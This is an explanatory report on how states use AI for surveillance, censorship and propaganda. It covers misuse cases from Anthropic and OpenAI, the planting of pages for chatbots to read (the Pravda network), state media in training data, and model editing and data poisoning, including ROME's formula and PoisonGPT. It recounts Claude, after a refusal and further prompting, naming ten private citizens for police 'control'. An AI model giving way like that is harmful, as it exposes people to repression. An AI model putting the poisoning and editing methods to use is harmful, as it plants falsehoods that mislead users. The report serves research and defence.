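In 2025 Marc Hofer, of the newsletter NetAskari, reported finding a collection of Chinese news articles and blog posts on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives its size as 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. China Media Project's *China’s AI Content Dragnet* (2025) examined a small part of the collection.

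Each article came with the same prompt, which told a language model to act as a careful "data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The prompt gave the final aim as filtering information for "public opinion monitoring services", which in China track online discussion so that officials can manage it. Most of the categories were ordinary, such as sport and culture, but the prompt gave the highest priority to military matters, social developments and current affairs. The only specific example in any category was Taiwan's political situation. When China Media Project gave the prompt to Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software can read.

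The articles included advice for people whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge, which a censor might well want to remove. They also included a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers, which matched the official line. The prompt had the model sort articles by subject, regardless of whether they were hostile or true. The dataset is therefore good evidence that somebody was automating the monitoring of public opinion, but not that the model deleted anything. Nobody has confirmed that Baidu made the dataset, or established whether a company or a regulator chose the categories.

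### From collected posts to a list of names

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers later stages of the process, with cases from China, Iran and Mali. At the collection stage, operators mostly used Claude for programming. A provincial unit in Qom, Iran, used Claude to build a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times that collected the identities of social media users. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used it to design a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The system writes a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from that feature.

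The next stage is scoring. A Chinese operation, probably a contractor with government clients, had Claude play a senior public opinion analyst, score news and social media content for political sensitivity, replace terms such as "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities", and turn the result into briefings for officials. The operation processed about 15 to 30 articles a day, which one person could easily read, so it probably saved more labour in writing than in reading. A commercial system, apparently from the surveillance company S2T, had Claude read posts by users in Iran and the Gulf in batches of about 25 and estimate each author's location, social group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic closed that account at the pilot stage.

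Scores become more dangerous when officials use them to choose whom to monitor. A second Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets with Claude's help and identified 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. The same organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. Both units fed data into a central system in which each person's file had fields for beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab marked "action".

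In China, a user linked to a police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", through measures such as stopping them from delivering petitions, summoning them for questioning, and closely watching their movements. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes scoring posts and choosing people for "control" as steps in one process. Anthropic's detailed account treats them as separate operations and does not indicate that a high score put anyone on the list.

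Another Chinese operation compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. Its templates included a field for each target's "grab handles", weaknesses that officials could exploit. According to Anthropic, this religious affairs unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic doesn't give the earlier headcount, so it is hard to tell how much labour the model replaced. The templated dossiers may also contain much less detail than those written by analysts.

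Some users were close to acting on what they learned. A local state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to look for potential informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, and noted which candidates had money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang. Claude drafted messages to them in Syrian dialect and translated the replies, but refused to help with covert interrogation. Anthropic could see these requests, but logs of this kind seldom record what happened to the targets.

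Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, urge AI companies to do more about such cases. Their commentary does not independently confirm the cases, because all of them come from Anthropic's report, as *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) notes. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing who governments target. This fits the cases, in which nearly all the targets belong to groups these governments have pursued for years. But if dossiers become cheap enough, governments could compile them on much less important people, and the ten private citizens may be an early sign of that.

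### "Cyber special operations"

The most detailed record of what happens after a critic is targeted comes from one ChatGPT user. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for secret campaigns against the Chinese Communist Party's critics at home and abroad. One of these campaigns targeted Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but about two weeks later the user returned with a report on its progress.

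The reports described a large organisation:

| | What the user claimed |
|---|---|
| Staff | 300 operators in the user's province, with equivalent teams in others |
| Accounts | Thousands, many of them fake |
| Platforms | Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat, and more than 300 foreign ones |
| Posts | Millions on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones |
| Methods | More than 100 named tactics |

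Several tactics used a platform's rules against dissidents. The operators said they had posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also made dozens of copies of his account so that people searching for him would find the fakes. When OpenAI checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account and a search for his name brought up impostors first. Five more impostor accounts had appeared on Bluesky, a rival network, all created on the same day in December 2024. In another case, the operators used more than 50 fake accounts against a pro-Taiwan user, sent the user terrorist images and filed false reports. The screenshots they attached as evidence were sometimes AI-generated.

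Other tactics aimed to frighten or discredit people. The operators spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported on such a rumour in 2023. They also published personal details of more than 20 dissidents on a website that OpenAI had already linked to a Chinese influence operation, and harassed Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", who publishes protest footage from inside China. Anthropic independently found a Chinese police unit using Claude to track Li's account.

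The reports repeatedly stressed the value of combining online and offline pressure. One described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China over a pro-Taiwan tweet. Others described making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then sharing photos of the posters online as if they were authentic. Operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. An official also described forging US county court documents to persuade a platform to remove content, though the operators did not complete the attempt.

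The user is known to have used ChatGPT mainly for editing. The user referred to other models that the teams ran on their own computers for monitoring, profiling targets, translating and writing posts. One monthly report listed DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams used these models. If they did, no AI company could see the more sensitive work.

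The user may have exaggerated, as people reporting to superiors often do. OpenAI matched several of the claims to public traces, including a rare hashtag, but it could not check most of the offline ones. One update reported more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. That is a poor result for propaganda, but harassment only has to reach its target. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether. Hui, Li and the pro-Taiwan user still had active accounts at the end of November 2025, but people who had already given up would be harder for OpenAI to find.

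### How a 1% error rate produces a million flags

Banned speech is rare compared with everything else people post, so even a good filter makes a lot of mistakes. Suppose that a platform carries 100 million posts, of which 100,000 contain banned speech. A filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- 100,000 banned posts × 90% = 90,000 correct flags
- 99,900,000 other posts × 1% = 999,000 wrong flags
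- 90,000 + 999,000 = 1,089,000 flags in total
- 90,000 ÷ 1,089,000 = about 8% of flagged posts are banned speech

The filter also misses 10,000 banned posts. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99.9% of the posts correctly. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (Wen, Crowe and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o detected sensitive messages about mental well-being with 99.5% accuracy. A platform cannot tell from this test-set score how many of its flags will be wrong when such messages are rare.

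A second check can make the flags much more accurate. If another model checked the flagged posts with the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would pass on 81,000 banned posts and only 9,990 others. About 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. If each person reviewed 1,000 posts a day, 91 people could review them in a day, compared with 1,089 for all the posts originally flagged. In practice, both models would often wrongly flag the same joke, so the gain would be smaller.

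A censor might skip the second check and delete every flagged post. With 11 wrong flags for each correct one, this makes sense if the censor considers leaving up a banned post more than 11 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. Chinese platforms have reason to think so. Ryan and colleagues explain that the state holds platforms responsible for what their users post, while users have no formal way to appeal. A platform can also rank a doubtful post lower, which its author may never notice. Wrong deletions may even help the censor, because people who cannot tell what is banned tend to avoid anything that might be.

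These errors annoy users and hide complaints that officials might want to hear about. They are more serious when the police visit people whose posts are flagged. If every flagged post had a different author and officers visited all of them, 11 out of 12 visits would be to someone who had posted nothing forbidden. Even a ruthless government therefore has a practical reason to have people check the list before it acts, though it may not check very carefully.

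### Where ordinary moderation overlaps

Platforms everywhere use similar software against spam, fraud and abuse, and few people would want to use a large platform without it. The calculation above applies to these filters too. Moderation differs from political censorship mainly in the rule being enforced and in what happens to the author. A moderator who removes a threat protects one user from another, and the author can usually read the rule and often appeal. A political censor protects the authorities from criticism, often under a rule the public has never seen, and may pass the author's name to the police.

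The tools for ordinary content moderation and political censorship overlap almost completely. Baidu sells one package that screens for pornography, advertising abuse and "prohibited content", and clients can adjust what it blocks. According to Ryan and colleagues, Baidu also reports having worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases. Its tools focus on fraud and cybercrime, but the company could give the police a dissident's name in the same way. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes training language models to predict which posts are censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The method is the same for all five countries, although their laws and courts are very different.

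Democracies also monitor lawful speech. American government agencies increasingly use AI tools to watch the social media accounts of protesters, students and journalists, according to *Stop the Chill* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to act. Looking for threats of violence at a planned march is ordinary police work, but keeping a file on everyone who says they will attend is much closer to the Chinese and Iranian cases, even if the software is the same and nobody deletes any posts.

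The complaints against Hui Bo are another kind of overlap, because the Chinese police have no authority over X and had to get its moderators, or their software, to act for them. A platform can partly defend itself by giving less weight to the number of complaints and more to the post itself. That would not always help the target, who may, after weeks of provocation, write a reply that does break the rules.

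## Planting propaganda in the sources that chatbots read

People with no access to a chatbot's settings can still influence its answers by publishing pages for it to read. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had "liberated" Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by the British non-profit Global Disinformation Index, this had not happened, so mainstream outlets did not report it, but Russian state-aligned sites did. When researchers asked Mistral Large whether Russia had taken the village, one of its answers was an unqualified yes.

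### How a planted page reaches an answer

Through retrieval, a false claim can enter an answer soon after publication:

1. A propagandist publishes an article about Volnoye, and a search engine adds it to its index.
2. A user asks a chatbot whether Russia has taken the village.
3. The chatbot sends a query to its search tool, which returns the pages that match best. If no reputable outlet has mentioned Volnoye, these may all be propaganda.
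4. The model bases its answer on those pages, with or without a link.

A chatbot's search tool can affect whether it cites propaganda. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) reports that Claude searches with Brave and Gemini with Google's own index, while ChatGPT has used both Bing and Google. In one test, Claude cited a site from the pro-Russian Pravda network for casualty figures in Ukraine, although no Pravda site appeared in Google's first 100 results for the same question.

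Absorption during training is slower:

1. Common Crawl, a public web archive, copies the article in one of its monthly collections of about 2 billion items.
2. A developer filters the collection, removes duplicates and trains a model on the rest.
3. Months later, the finished model may repeat the claim even with search switched off, and without a link.

Some propaganda has entered the training data of language models. DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that Common Crawl contains articles from Pravda, from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. The group got the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training, to reproduce some of this material almost word for word. The model had evidently learned the text, but a finished chatbot would not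 necessarily present it as true.

### The Pravda network

Pravda, Russian for "truth", is a network of about 150 websites that produce no original content. They republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). About 40 of them are Russian-language sites named after parts of Ukraine. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst linked the network, previously known as Portal Kombat, to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. During 2024 the network expanded to more countries and languages in Europe, Africa and Asia.

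The sites seem to have few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (February 2025) examined 108 of the network's newer domains and subdomains. It concluded that these largely identical, automated pages appeared intended to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. Publishing large amounts of material so that language models will absorb or cite it is called LLM grooming.

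The idea became widely known a week later through NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He had told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists in Moscow had the idea, but not that Pravda's operators built the network for that purpose.

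Accounts of NewsGuard's report differ on how the claims reached the chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes them to training data, while NewsGuard's own summary refers to "retrieved data". Seven of the ten chatbots directly cited Pravda articles, according to Nukta, so retrieval must explain at least some of the answers.

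Pravda's articles can also reach chatbots through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them in Wikipedia's references and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. In Siskind's tests, chatbots cited Wikipedia in response to 80% of questions, more often than any other source. Detector Media's *LLM grooming* also relays an allegation against Israel, that it commissioned websites to change how GPT models answer questions about antisemitism in the United States.

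### Five audits, with rates from 5% to 71%

Three groups have measured how often chatbots repeat false or contested claims. NewsGuard tested chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question from two cities, using four separate copies of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention, and analysed 128 answers from each.

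Two other groups counted citations instead. One was the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism. Its paper *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) collected 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from four chatbots in five languages. The other was Siskind's team at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, and ended each with an instruction to cite sources.

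| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Was a citation enough? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (NewsGuard, March 2025) | False stories from Pravda sites | Repeating the story | No | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues (academics, October 2025) | Kremlin claims, some well known and some obscure | Confirming the claim | No; Pravda links, counted separately, appeared in 8% | 5% |
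| Maristany de las Casas (ISD, October 2025) | Neutral, biased and malicious questions on five topics | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | Yes | 18% |
| Siskind (FDD, March 2026) | Neutral and biased questions on three conflicts | Citing a state-aligned outlet from any country | Yes | 57% |
| Global Disinformation Index (October 2026) | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | No | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

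### Why the rates differ so much

An audit's results depend heavily on the questions it uses. In the ISD audit, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones, which demanded support for a fixed opinion. For example, one neutral question was how European states support Ukrainian refugees, and the malicious version was a request for sources on refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

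Alyukov and colleagues' results also depend on how obscure the claim is. They asked each question 32 times in all:

| Type of question | Example | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|
| 3 general | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 0 of 96 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's report | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 14 of 160 (9%) |
| 5 specific | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing weapons in Armenia? | 20 of 160 (13%) |

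The Global Disinformation Index asked only about neglected subjects, so its 70% figure measures how chatbots perform in unfavourable conditions. If one in a hundred questions about the war concerned such a subject, and chatbots repeated the propaganda in 70% of those cases and never otherwise, the overall rate would be 0.7%. Nobody has published the real share of questions that concern neglected subjects, so Alyukov and colleagues want companies to release aggregate data on what users ask.

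Definitions matter almost as much. When Claude answered the question about Volnoye, it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. This is a good answer, but it still counts towards the 70%. The Global Disinformation Index also worked out how many of the repeated claims each model presented as true, which allows a stricter rate:

- Claude: 70% repeated × 28% of those presented as true = about 20% of answers
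- Mistral: 71% repeated × 48% of those presented as true = about 34% of answers

These rates are much closer to NewsGuard's 33%, although Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard also mixed repeated claims with claims that the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard has not published its full set of prompts. In an earlier audit, it asked about each story neutrally, with leading questions and as a "malign actor", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If it did so again, harder prompts would explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Timing may also explain some of it, because Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, which gave companies time to react. In an informal retest described by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the same stories as false.

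Chatbots can cite a propaganda site without endorsing its claims. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links in Alyukov and colleagues' test, only four used the link to support a false claim. But about a third of the others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one warned that the site was a source of disinformation. Siskind argues that links do harm even when the answer is balanced, because readers who follow them will find more extreme material. This is possible, although many people who get news from chatbots rarely click on the links.

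The FDD's 57% rate also depends on which outlets it counted. Al Jazeera, which gets most of its money from the government of Qatar, appeared in 52% of cases. If both figures cover the same answers, only 5% of answers cited another state-aligned outlet without also citing Al Jazeera. Without Al Jazeera on the list, the rate could be anywhere between 5% and 57%, depending on how often the other outlets appeared alongside it. The ISD counted only Russian sources and found just two Pravda links in 300 answers.

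Language may matter as well. The ISD saw little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but it did not test Russian. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. Policy Genome notes that a source's presence in the search results doesn't prove that the model used it.

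*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a much larger study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggests, even when asked about a Kremlin narrative. When the models do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier overestimates mainly to the audits' small scale. But a small sample makes a rate less precise, not necessarily too high, and the audits' hand-picked questions seem a likelier reason for the overestimates.

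### Grooming or data voids?

A data void is a subject that few reliable sources cover, so whoever publishes on it supplies the answer. Before NewsGuard's report on grooming appeared, its co-chief executive, Crovitz, had used data voids to explain why models spread Russian disinformation. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, he called the models "unintentional collaborators" because misinformation sites are often the only news available to them. Sadeghi also distinguished accidental exposure from deliberate grooming in a 2025 article for Lawfare.

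Alyukov and colleagues tested the two explanations. They reasoned that if grooming worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but the links appeared only for narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The network also translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, while somebody looking for data voids would be expected to choose subjects with little coverage.

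This reasoning is only partly convincing. An operator who publishes millions of articles on everything will fill many data voids without looking for them. Reputable outlets would still rank higher for well-covered questions, so successful grooming through retrieval could produce the same pattern. Riddle Russia likewise argues that the findings of NewsGuard and of Alyukov and colleagues are compatible.

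Data voids also do not explain all the false answers. Of the 21 that supported disinformation, about 14 came from Gemini, which never cited Pravda. Gemini may have drawn on other sites or on its training, or made a mistake. Its answers to the same question differed in 17% of comparisons, versus 3–4% for the other chatbots, which suggests chance played a part. Alyukov and colleagues cannot rule out that the chatbots invented the claims, but they think it unlikely because several chatbots supported the same claims and none made up web addresses.

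Siskind found that Pravda or the Russian news agency TASS appeared in the citations for 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine, including the one on casualties, even though newspapers around the world have covered that subject for years. She attributes this to which sources chatbots can access, citing a survey by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. State media are usually free and open to crawlers. A subject that newspapers cover well may therefore be close to a data void for a chatbot.

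A case from Armenia shows how hard it is to trace a chatbot's answer to a particular campaign. In March 2026, fake videos showed two rock musicians, Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, criticising the Armenian prime minister. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, later asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised the prime minister, and 11 of the 24 answers were yes. They present these answers as evidence that the fake videos had influenced the chatbots. But when Claude answered in Russian, its main example was another musician, Serj Tankian, and the journalists could find no such criticism from him. A plausible guess by the model would explain that answer as well as the videos do.

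Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, since grooming is a motive for publishing propaganda and a data void lets that propaganda into a chatbot's answer. Data voids, including those that publishers create by blocking crawlers, explain fairly well when propaganda appears, but Pravda's motive remains uncertain. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and 3.6 million articles would impress a superior even if no chatbot ever used them.

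### State media in training data

Governments can also influence language models without meaning to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Nature*, found that ChatGPT was more likely to call China a democracy in Chinese than in English, and traced a possible cause in several steps.

Researchers compared the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text derived from Common Crawl, with two sets of state material. These were 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with this material, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between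 3% and 24%.

The training text of commercial models is secret, so Waight and colleagues gave these models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so the state media material was probably in their training text.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer was that China "is not an autocratic country", whereas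 after the same amount of random web text its answer was that China is autocratic.

This experiment provides the best causal evidence, but it used a fairly small model that knew little Chinese. The model also received the propaganda in concentrated form, whereas a commercial developer would mix it with far more other text. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

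They therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language and had nine assistants choose the one more favourable to China's government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the subject was not China. Across 37 other countries, each home to most speakers of a language, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free.

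The comparison between countries is a correlation. People living under repression may write less criticism even if officials don't script their articles, though that is also a result of state control. When Messing, a co-author of the study, reran the tests on current models, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, and these models completed far more of the state media phrases than the older ones had.

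The risk is probably greatest in languages with little text online. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much of the text in FineWeb, another large collection based on Common Crawl, came from state media:

| Language | Share of pages from state media |
|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| English | 0.2–0.6%, depending on the date |
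| Chinese | 0.2% |

These figures include independent public broadcasters. The Chinese figure is well below Waight's 1.64% because Li and colleagues count only state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last jump happened mainly because independent publishers started blocking crawlers to protect their work, which left the remaining state media text more one-sided.

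Li and colleagues also tested retrieval by asking four older models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories. When a model read a country's state media, its answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly for articles in English, which governments aim at foreigners. Pooling articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages. Li and colleagues measured factuality as agreement with Wikipedia, which favours Wikipedia as a source, and found that state media made answers less factual while Wikipedia made them more so.

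Training leaves some models more prone to repeating propaganda than others. In June 2026 the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models, without web search, on 75 questions about Russian propaganda narratives. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its grades.

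### Exclusion lists, labels and who writes them

The Global Disinformation Index proposes a regularly updated exclusion list of sites that hostile states use, and has tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. The list reduced the number of answers whose search results included these sites from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the propaganda claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), and the sample was too small to show a difference. Claude may have found the claims on sites that were not on the list.

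A blocklist of websites misses propaganda that has been copied to sites not on the list. ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes that an Azerbaijani site had reposted, and blocking RT's own address would not have caught it. In Waight and colleagues' data, only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so removing all of these from the training text would leave 88% of the material in place. Developers also cannot easily remove the influence of particular documents from a finished model without damaging it.

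Chatbots do not always exclude outlets that are already on sanctions lists. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots still gave users access to sanctioned Russian outlets. Nilsson-Julien (2026) had reported in July that Gemini was among the chatbots citing a sanctioned outlet.

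Siskind wants AI companies to compile their own lists, with help from regional experts, and to rank state-aligned outlets lower. She argues that state alignment is easier to establish than bias because it depends on ownership, editorial independence and press freedom. Maristany de las Casas prefers a shared list that companies would develop with outside groups. The Global Disinformation Index has compiled exclusion lists for advertisers, so it has an interest in recommending this approach.

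State alignment can be hard to judge, however. Li and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that classes both Al Jazeera and RT as state-controlled. In 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to state-controlled. A company that followed it mechanically would then have had to treat Voice of America like RT. Asking the models does not settle such questions. When Siskind's team asked Claude to pick out the state-aligned outlets from a list, it missed Iran's Press TV and added a Cuban agency that was not on the list.

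Labelling sources is probably safer than excluding them, because a source labelled by mistake stays visible. Labelling also lets people see what Moscow claims, which journalists and Ukrainians may need to know. Both the ISD and the FDD recommend labels, the ISD as an alternative to blocking. But a label on a link is not enough if the answer itself states the claim as fact. The Global Disinformation Index also found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, which would leave no link to label. Claude's answer about Volnoye avoided the problem by stating in the text who had made the claim and that nobody else had confirmed it.

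Alyukov and colleagues would rather address data voids than use a blacklist. They suggest that search engines warn chatbots when a query has few reliable results, and work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance. But newsrooms can't publish a denial for every village that Russia claims to have captured. For subjects that newspapers already cover, AI companies would probably help more by paying publishers to let chatbots read their articles.

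## Altering what a model or a reference work states as fact

People can change what a chatbot states as fact by planting pages for it to retrieve, editing the model's parameters or placing false text in its training data (data poisoning). They can also alter a reference work, which can mislead its readers and add falsehoods to the output of models that cite it or train on it. Slanted encyclopedias are well documented. Researchers have demonstrated model editing and data poisoning in experiments, but there is no well-documented case of anyone using either to spread a political falsehood.

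### Editing one fact in a model

A GPT model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that supply such answers. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model tended to get the answer wrong, then restored the model's original internal values one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the most important values were in the middle layers, at the point where the model finishes processing the subject's name.

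Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one of these layers as a lookup table. The layer is a grid of numbers, W. It receives a list of numbers k, the key, which represents the subject, and returns another list v, the value, which carries facts about that subject. To change a fact, ROME chooses a new value v* and adjusts W so that this key returns v* and other keys change as little as possible. If the layer's usual keys are spread evenly in all directions, the formula is:

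new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row. The full version has an extra term that steers the change away from keys the layer often receives. In two dimensions, suppose that W is the identity, which returns every key unchanged. The key is (1, 0), and the editor wants it to return (0, 1):

- Wk = (1, 0), the old value
- v* − Wk = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), the correction needed
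- kᵀk = 1, so the grid to add is (−1, 1) times (1, 0), with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0)
- The new W has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a partly related subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The unrelated key is at right angles to the edited one, so the edit doesn't affect it. The third key overlaps with the edited one and changes in proportion to that overlap. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have far more room for keys that barely overlap. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test statements.

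In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin showed in *PoisonGPT* how someone might misuse model editing. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI". The page warned visitors, according to the AI Incident Database, that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after Huynh and Hardouin announced what they had done.

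The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark was within 0.1% of the original's. Huynh and Hardouin present this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits, but ToxiGen is about hateful language, so there was no reason to expect it to catch an error about the moon. Their company was also about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from. PoisonGPT is still a fair demonstration that a doctored model can look normal to someone who doesn't ask the right question.

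Direct edits also tend to be shallow. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time: a persuasive system prompt, a more recent editing method than ROME, and further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. The edited models often picked up one aspect of a claim without applying it elsewhere. The models trained on documents used the claims in practical tasks. One that was trained on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F wrote the higher temperature into software for a smart oven. These models also mostly stuck to the claims through a four-turn debate with another model.

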